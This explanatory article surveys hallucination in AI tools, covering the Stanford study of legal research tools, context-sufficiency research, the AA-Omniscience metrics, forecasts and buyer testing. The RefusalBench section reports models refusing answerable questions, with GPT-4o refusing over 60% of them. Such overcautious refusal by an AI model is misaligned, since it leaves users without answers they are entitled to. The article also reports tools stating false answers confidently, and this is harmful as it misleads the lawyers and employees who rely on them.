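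The process can fail in four ways. Suppose an employee asks for the birthday of Anna Weber, the finance director. Her file may give the wrong date because of a typing error. The search may return the file of a different Anna Weber. It may return an announcement of the director's appointment that doesn't mention her birthday, and the model may give a date anyway. Or it may return the right page, which says she was born on 12 October and joined the company on 3 July, and the model may answer 3 July.

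### Three tools and 202 legal questions

Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool search court decisions, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4 without giving it any documents.

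The researchers registered their 202 questions publicly before the test so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice material. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that prosecutors can charge a pedestrian with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

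The researchers graded the responses by hand. An accurate response was correct and cited sources that supported it. An incomplete one declined to answer, or was correct but cited nothing. A hallucination contained something false or cited a source that did not support the claim. For example, a response that correctly says the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for this would count as a hallucination. A grader who hadn't seen the original labels agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48 responses.

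| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% | 175 words |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which suggests that retrieval helps. But the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", to make its answers comparable with those of the legal tools, and this may account for some of its errors. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was also low because it left questions unanswered. When it gave a complete answer, it hallucinated about as often as GPT-4, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*.

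The ranking of the two Thomson Reuters tools depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a false answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, Westlaw's tool scores 9 points per 100 questions and Ask Practical Law AI about 3. If it does three times as much harm, they score −57 and about −31. Lexis+ AI scores 48 in the first case and 14 in the second. These scores assume that lawyers act on the answers without checking them. The researchers advise against this, but consider the tools valuable as a first step in legal research.

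Longer answers contain more statements that could be false, which partly explains Westlaw's result. If Lexis+ AI's complete answers had been as long as Westlaw's, and their rate of errors per word had stayed the same, about 31% would have contained an error. That is higher than the actual 21% but still well below Westlaw's 44%.

### Errors with the right document in hand

Each tool displays the documents it found, so Magesh and colleagues could compare them with the answer and suggest what went wrong. They could not see exactly which passages the model had received, and many errors had several causes. They judged that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while faulty reasoning contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, which often found relevant documents and then misread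 them.

Some searches failed because similar words can have different legal meanings. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. They also described a plane crash and asked whether a court should grant the airline's motion to dismiss. Ask Practical Law AI found articles about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence. The tool would have had to identify that legal issue before it could search for the right sources.

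Outdated sources are a particular problem in law, because a decision stays in the database after a later court overturns it. For example, Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. The error apparently came from a 1996 decision that a later Supreme Court ruling had probably invalidated.

Lexis+ AI also answered a question based on a false premise. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with a plaintiff called William Luther, probably because the search had matched the name. It could have replied that it had found no opinions by this judge. It did better on some other false premises, and the three tools and GPT-4 seldom hallucinated by agreeing with a user's mistake.

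The misreadings are the hardest errors to notice. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*. In a case about the online game Second Life, it presented a statement by the defendant as the court's view. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as in force, citing the decision that struck it down. Anyone who followed the link would have found a real case on the right subject and had to read it to discover the mistake.

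A safeguard may have made some of Westlaw's errors harder to find. The researchers repeatedly saw its tool state a rule from an overturned case without citing the case. They suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a warning flag. If so, readers saw the doubtful statement without the citation that would have alerted them.

### The vendors' objections

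Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include it. The company then objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, saying that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into statutes and court decisions. Its statement appears in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The objection was fair, but the company then provided access to the tool it had recommended. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that this tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

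Mike Dahn, who ran product management for Westlaw, responded that internal tests had shown about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Both figures could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. But a blog post quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the vendors have not published their internal data. Outsiders therefore can't check the 90% or find out how many of the remaining answers were wrong and how many were missing. Dahn encouraged customers to compare the accuracy of competing products themselves.

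LexisNexis treated the first version of the study as a victory. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, it stressed that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters's. It also said it had promised only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, not that its answers were perfect. The links do lead to real documents, so the claim is true in a narrow sense. But Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet the same standard.

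### What has changed since 2024

The rates from 2024 are a poor guide to how often today's legal tools err. According to LLRX, the study covered neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Thomson Reuters's new version of CoCounsel, released that August. The models inside the tools have changed as well. In August 2026 Thomson Reuters announced its own model, Thomson, which came first in three of seven comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026).

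Thomson Reuters (2026) also describes an internal test that lawyers and engineers spent more than 15,000 hours building. It has hundreds of tasks written by lawyers, each with a reference answer. Neither this test nor the comparison of models is an independent replication of the 2024 study, and a law firm could not tell from a good score on either how often the finished product misstates a case it has found.

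A 2026 court decision shows that this kind of error still happens. In *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined two briefs that a lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel. The judges became suspicious because the first file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. The briefs also misrepresented two of the court's own decisions. In one, the lawyer said the court had reversed a sentencing increase that it had upheld.

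All the sources were real, so checking that they existed would have found nothing wrong, although the same check would have exposed ChatGPT's inventions in *Mata*. The lawyer, who had practised for 40 years, had spent six hours working on the first draft. He admitted that the AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked them properly. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal. It wrote that lawyers need to know how a tool can mislead them "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". A single case can't show how common these errors are.

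### When the passage does not contain the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated errors that occur when the model has the information it needs from errors that occur when it doesn't. They call a passage sufficient if it has enough information for a definite, plausible answer, even if that answer is false. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A search could easily return the first version, because it is about the right person and subject.

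The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label passages as sufficient or insufficient, after checking that it agreed with people on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They tested several models on three sets of questions. Retrieval increased the share of correct answers but made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%.

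Much of this drop is desirable, because a model that has found the answer should give it. But when the passages were insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident, although they did not test this explanation. If they are right, adding documents can replace an "I don't know" with a false answer.

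Refusing to answer whenever the passage is insufficient would discard many correct answers, since the leading models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they could answer without the passage, or the passage supplied the part they were missing, and sometimes they guessed correctly between two options.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right:

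score = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = a + b × confidence + c × sufficient

Here "confidence" is the model's estimate, and "sufficient" is 1 if the passage is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The researchers fitted the numbers a, b and c to questions with known answers. The system answers only if the score is above a threshold. The system's owner can raise the threshold for medical questions and lower it for brainstorming.

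Compared with confidence alone, this improved the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10% in the better cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5% on one set of questions when it answered about 70% of them. If that means five percentage points, a company asking 1,000 questions would get 35 fewer wrong answers among the 700 it received. For the small model Gemma on the hardest set, c was zero, so the label added nothing. The researchers also tried fine-tuning models on examples whose answer was "I don't know", but those models still made things up more often than they abstained.

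### How well models refuse

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice when a passage can't support an answer. It started with 100 questions that all the leading models in the study could answer from a single passage. Language models then altered the questions or passages to introduce an ambiguity, a contradiction, a missing fact, a false premise, the wrong level of detail or a request for an opinion. The model being tested was still supposed to answer if the change was mild, but otherwise it had to refuse and give the right reason. A second test used several documents for each question.

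On single passages, Claude 4 Sonnet did best, with 73.0% of the refusals correct. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. These scores understate the models' safety, because a refusal for the wrong reason also counted as a failure. If a user asks for last year's revenue and the documents give two conflicting figures, a model that declines to answer still protects the user, even if it wrongly says the figure is missing.

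The models also refused questions they should have answered. On single passages, GPT-4o refused more than 60% of these, though it answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused. The models recognised a plainly missing fact most easily. They did much worse when the passage had the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asked for a city's average income. Letting Claude reason for up to 4,096 tokens before answering improved its refusals by less than one percentage point.

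These models are also well behind current ones, and newer results on refusal are limited. Smaller open models leaned towards answering many of the unanswerable questions in Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 study, which included some about passages that lacked the answer. Training models to reason may make them worse at abstaining. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which such training reduced models' ability to abstain by an average of 24%. This fits the evidence that binary rewards discourage abstention.

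### What clean company data can fix

Terlyha argues in TechRadar that AI amplifies the weaknesses in a company's data, and cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that companies would abandon 60% of AI projects through 2026 for lack of suitable data. That prediction is not evidence about fabrication, but documents clearly matter to a system that searches them. If a company's files contain two versions of the parental leave policy, its AI assistant may accurately quote the old one.

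Data governance means deciding who owns each document, who corrects it and when it expires. The table shows how much data governance can help with each failure.

| Failure | What data governance can do | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| The source is wrong or outdated | A lot: owners correct mistakes and withdraw old versions | Clear warnings on old documents that have to stay in the collection |
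| The search returns the wrong passage | Something: there are fewer duplicates, and labels such as date and country help the software filter | Search software that works on employees' real questions |
| The passage doesn't settle the question, but the model answers anyway | A little: new documents can fill known gaps | A check for sufficiency, a confidence threshold or a model that abstains well |
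| The model misstates a good passage | Almost nothing, though clearer writing may help | A more accurate model, and a person who reads the passage |

The legal tools are a good test of the claim that clean data prevents fabrication, because few companies look after their documents as carefully as legal publishers do. Ask Practical Law AI searches articles that more than 650 lawyers create and maintain, yet nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. When the researchers asked which standard applies to abortion restrictions, it gave one that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. All three articles it cited, including one with "Overturning" in its title, discussed the change.

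This comparison shows that careful editing was not enough to prevent errors, but not how much it helped, since nobody tested the tool on a badly kept library. A company also can't govern documents outside its control, so an assistant that searches the web may still repeat something like the April Fools' story about microscopic bees.

Retrieval therefore helps a lot when the model lacks a fact that a document contains, but it helps much less when the model answers without adequate grounds. If a company's assistant invents answers to questions that the company's documents don't cover, cleaning those documents will help little.

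### Testing a system before buying it

A buyer can test for all four failures with a few hundred questions about the company's own documents, which employees should write in their own words. Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks overstate how well AI will serve people without lawyers, because experts have removed the irrelevant details and put the facts in order. An employee who asks "how much leave do I get" may not say which country they work in, and the right response may be to ask.

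The test should include at least these kinds of question:

- questions that one current document answers
- questions on which an old document and a current one disagree
- questions that require information from several documents
- questions that the documents discuss but cannot answer
- questions with a false premise, such as one about a benefit the company has never offered

The buyer should score each kind of question separately, so that good results on easy questions don't hide the fact that a system answers every impossible one. Someone should also open the cited passages and check that they support the answers.

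When an answer is wrong, the buyer can paste the correct passage into the prompt and ask again. If the new answer is right, the search was probably at fault. If it is still wrong, better search won't fix the problem, and the buyer should try another model.

Removing documents is a good way to test whether a system will say that it can't find an answer. The buyer takes 50 questions that the system answered correctly, deletes the documents that contain the answers, and asks again. The questions should be about internal matters, because a model may be able to answer questions about public facts from its training. Even if the system says all 50 times that it can't find the answer, the true rate of unfounded answers could be as high as about 6%, so a company that can't tolerate such errors needs a larger test.

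The results will not stay valid for long. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's responses changing during testing, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after they finished. A buyer should keep the test questions private, so that the vendor can't tune the system to them, and run them again after every major update.

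## Waiting for better models, and the error rates since 2023

An update can also remove a problem that a company has paid to work around. Some of the engineers Liu and Lin interviewed regarded hallucinations as normal for a young technology, which suggests that waiting would fix them. Several people in the AI industry have predicted how long that would take.

### Forecasts with dates

In June 2023 Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist in Delhi whose AI systems invent recipes, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about hallucinations. Altman thought it would take "a year and a half, two years" to get the problem to "a much, much better place", and that by then "we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will*).

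Altman's forecast was for some time between December 2024 and June 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, and its technical report showed that both made things up more often than the older o1 on PersonQA, a test of questions about people. o4-mini's rate was 48%, three times that of o1. That September, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had significantly fewer hallucinations but that they remained "a fundamental challenge for all large language models". Altman was right to expect progress, but it came later than he thought, and people still talk about the problem.

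Raza Habib, who founded the AI company Humanloop, said in April 2024 that hallucination would be solved "within a year" (Royle, 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*). He thought that before developers train a model on human preferences, its confidence closely matches its accuracy, so they only had to find a way to preserve this calibration. OpenAI's chart of GPT-4 supports the first claim, but preserving calibration would not have been enough, since even a calibrated model can state a guess as fact. The year he gave ended in April 2025, the month OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini.

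The shortest forecast comes second-hand from Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus says that LinkedIn's founder, Reid Hoffman, offered in 2023 to bet him any amount of money that hallucinations would go away in three months, but then turned down a bet of $100,000.

The forecast that has held up best had no date. Shane Orlick, the president of the writing-software company Jasper, told O'Brien in 2023 that he didn't know whether the technology would ever be perfect, but that it would probably keep getting better. It has improved since then, with some setbacks. But his forecast is of little use to a business deciding whether to pay for a safeguard this year, which needs to know how much the technology has improved.

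### A hallucination rate that leaves out the right answers

Many of the recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for leading models. The models can't search for answers and are told to answer only if they are confident.

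Another model grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four groups, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

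hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves the correct answers out of the denominator. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. To get the error rate as a share of all questions, multiply it by the share of questions that the model did not answer correctly:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, had a hallucination rate of 86%, according to the personal blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026). An earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, put the model's accuracy at 57%. The model therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all the questions.

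Writers often misstate how the hallucination rate is calculated. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as "incorrect answers divided by total answers" and reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved 54% accuracy with an 88% hallucination rate. By that definition, the model's correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the questions, which is impossible. The true error rate was about 40%.

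The blog post explains the measure correctly but has the tagline "GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2", based on rates of 86% and 28%. GPT-5.5 would give users three times as many false answers only if both models answered about the same share of questions correctly. If GLM-5.2 answered only 30% correctly, its error rate across all questions would be about 20%, and GPT-5.5's would be less than twice as high.

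*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) presents that figure as the rate at which Google's newer model hallucinates on factual questions. The article compares it with rates of 3.3% to 7% from a summarising test, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash had the 3.3% rate. But The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a rate of 88% for a model of the same name on AA-Omniscience. Only the summarising test gives the model the facts it needs, and the two tests use different denominators, so their results should not be compared directly.

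### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can improve by learning more answers or by guessing less when it doesn't know, and a new version may do one without the other. The table lists some leading models in rough order of release. I calculated all the error rates. Where Artificial Analysis didn't publish a hallucination rate, I calculated it from the accuracy and score they did publish. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, except those for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1, which I calculated.

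| Model | Correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised test) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

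Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous best accuracy by 14 points, but its hallucination rate was the same as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it didn't answer correctly, it was just as likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. At the same hallucination rate, a more accurate model still makes fewer errors overall, because the rate applies to fewer questions. A model with 40% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate gives wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 60%, or 53% of all questions.

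The accuracy of the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, hardly changed, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, but the number of wrong answers fell by almost half. Its score of 33, derived from figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, implies that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Users who looked only at accuracy would have seen no reason to upgrade.

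Claude Fable 5.1 scored level with Fable 5 because a higher hallucination rate offset its gain in accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 23.8% of all questions, up from 22.0%. A company that upgraded from Fable 5 would have had slightly more correct answers and slightly more false ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

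*KGHaluBench* (2026), a different test, shows how abstention affects hallucination rates when knowledge is equal. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the people and things in the test correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and abstained on the rest, about 31%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and abstained on about 3%.

A model that knows very little can therefore have a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. In one version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. If such a model answered 5% of the questions correctly, it would get about 1% wrong and give no answer to nearly all the rest. OpenAI's explanation for why small models can do well on this measure is that a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some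 has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

Artificial Analysis reports that accuracy rises strongly with size among models with downloadable weights. Jackson and colleagues found no similar pattern for guessing, since models with high general ability did not reliably have low hallucination rates. Someone who waits for larger models can reasonably expect them to know more, but whether they also guess less depends on how developers train them.

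### How far the rates have fallen

People who say the technology is still young are right that it has improved a great deal. When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, the top-scoring model, Claude 4.1 Opus, gave 36 correct answers for every 31 wrong ones. Only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, which is what a program that never answers would score. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 has 79% accuracy and a score of 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which means it gives 79 correct answers for every 12 wrong ones.

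The comparison probably understates the progress, because the revised test drops questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the progress. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models the average difference in score between the two sets was only 0.2 points.

These questions are difficult for a model without a search tool, so an office should not expect the same 12% error rate. The rate could be lower for common questions and higher for questions about a company's internal affairs. The instruction to answer only when confident also reduces errors, and many real prompts lack it.

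Gemini 4 Carbon reflects a different trade-off. If Voss is right that it answers at least 45% of the questions correctly, its hallucination rate of 4.2% means it gets at most 2.3% of all questions wrong. Its accuracy can't be much above 65%, or its score would have put it in the top three, which are all versions of Fable 5.2. So it gives no answer or only a partly correct one to somewhere between a third and a half of the questions.

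Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, Fable 5.2 is better. For the company whose wrong answers do nine times as much harm, Fable 5.2 would score −29 points per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon at least 24, if the company's questions were like these.

OpenAI's own figures also show a large fall. Its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 4 Carbon's identical figure comes from a different test, so the match is a coincidence. On the same version of AA-Omniscience, Astra scored 44 and Fable 5.1 scored 43.

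The internal figure is hard to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's rate changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. GPT-5.6 Sol's changed from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the set-up. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the technical report doesn't give the number of questions. Astra did far better than its predecessor in both versions of the announcement, so the improvement is fairly certain. But a buyer can't tell whether 4.2% means one false answer in 24 or, as on AA-Omniscience, something else.

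The total number of false answers can rise even as the error rate falls. If a model's error rate falls by two thirds while people ask it four times as many questions, it gives a third more false answers. This may be why American court cases about lawyers' invented citations multiplied between 2023 and 2026 although the models improved. Duke University Libraries warned about invented answers in spring 2023 and was still warning about them in 2026.

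### The argument that fabrication is inevitable

Others, such as the linguist Emily Bender, draw the opposite conclusion. "This isn't fixable," she told O'Brien in 2023. She argued that language models only ever make things up, and that when the result is correct, "that is by chance". The first claim fairly describes how models generate text, but the second is hard to reconcile with a model that gives the exact answer to 79% of questions that normally take an expert, since random names and numbers would almost never be right. Bender also predicted that the remaining errors would be in obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them. The legal research tools that misstated real decisions fit that prediction well.

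Willy Seyama, the founder of a South African AI start-up, told a conference in July 2026 that fabricated citations are "not a bug that a future update is able to remove" (quoted in Malinga, 2026, *‘Cognitive surrender’ fuels AI hallucinations*). His reason was that models predict the next word from probabilities.

The mathematical argument that hallucination is inevitable comes from a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues, and Mohsin and colleagues build on it. The basic proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models, which shows only that such a set of answers exists. It leaves open whether facts like birthdays, court decisions or sales figures resemble that set.

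Mohsin and colleagues have another theorem that avoids this weakness because it concerns a real question, whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Any model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could store the correct answers for those in a table and use the model for the rest, which would create the program that Turing proved impossible.

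But the theorem applies only to models that must answer "yes" or "no". A system that can also abstain could run the program for an hour, answer "yes" if it finishes, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would leave many questions unanswered, but it would never state a falsehood. OpenAI argues more generally that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

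Mohsin and colleagues also claim that the basic proof can be extended to show that every model fails infinitely often, not just once. (Their proof contains a slip. It tests question number k on model number k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model comes up only once. Going through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on fixes this.) Infinitely many failures may still not affect users, because there are infinitely many possible questions and people ask hardly any of them. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail infinitely often without any user noticing.

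Suzuki, a mathematician at the University of Hong Kong, makes this objection in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Suzuki accepts the theorem but denies that it can explain the errors people meet in practice. The probability of an error on the questions people actually ask is what matters to a user, and the theorem puts no lower limit on it.

The reply about abstention shows only that a model can avoid fabricating, which it could do by answering nothing. A useful model has to abstain on the right questions, and the signals that models have about their own gaps are imperfect. Nobody has yet built a model that answers nearly everything and never makes anything up. Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that developers can get the error rate on hard questions down to about 2%, but only by leaving a large share of them without a full answer.

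### What each belief does to safeguards

Waiting can be sensible when a safeguard is expensive. Suppose a company's assistant gives 60 wrong answers a month that cost $18 each to fix, and a check that would catch half of them costs $5,000 to set up. The check saves $540 a month and pays for itself in just over nine months. If a new model halves the number of errors after six months, the check takes about three months longer to pay for itself. If the new model removes nearly all the errors, the check never pays for itself. A manager would have concluded from the forecasts of 2023 and 2024 that the last case was the likely one.

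A company can reduce this risk by choosing safeguards that will still work with the next model, such as a set of test questions, a rule that somebody opens every cited source, and a way to pass doubtful questions to staff. A prompt tuned to the current model may not work with the next one, and a confidence threshold will have to be set again.

The test questions are worth having even for a company that plans to rely on upgrades. o4-mini was newer than o1 but fabricated three times as often on PersonQA, and Fable 5.1 guessed more than Fable 5. Upgrades also can't provide correct answers to questions when the information isn't available. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100% for this reason, regardless of model size or search and reasoning ability. If the finance director has never told anyone her birthday, a better model can only become more likely to abstain instead of guessing.

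People who think fabrication is inevitable have no reason to wait for better models. Seyama recommends verifying text before publishing it, however good models become, and this is sound advice whether or not he is right about the cause. He is also developing a verification product. His advice to have the AI tool check its own output is weaker, as is his advice to stay with a single model, because asking a second model the same question can catch a pure guess.

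The belief that false answers are a fixed property of language models does more harm when a company chooses a model or negotiates with a vendor. Buyers who hold it have little reason to ask whether a system can abstain, or to compare how often different systems guess. According to arrowtsx.dev, hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience in June 2026 ranged from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 36% and GPT-5.5 at 86%. All of these models predict the next word, so next-word prediction can't explain the differences between them.
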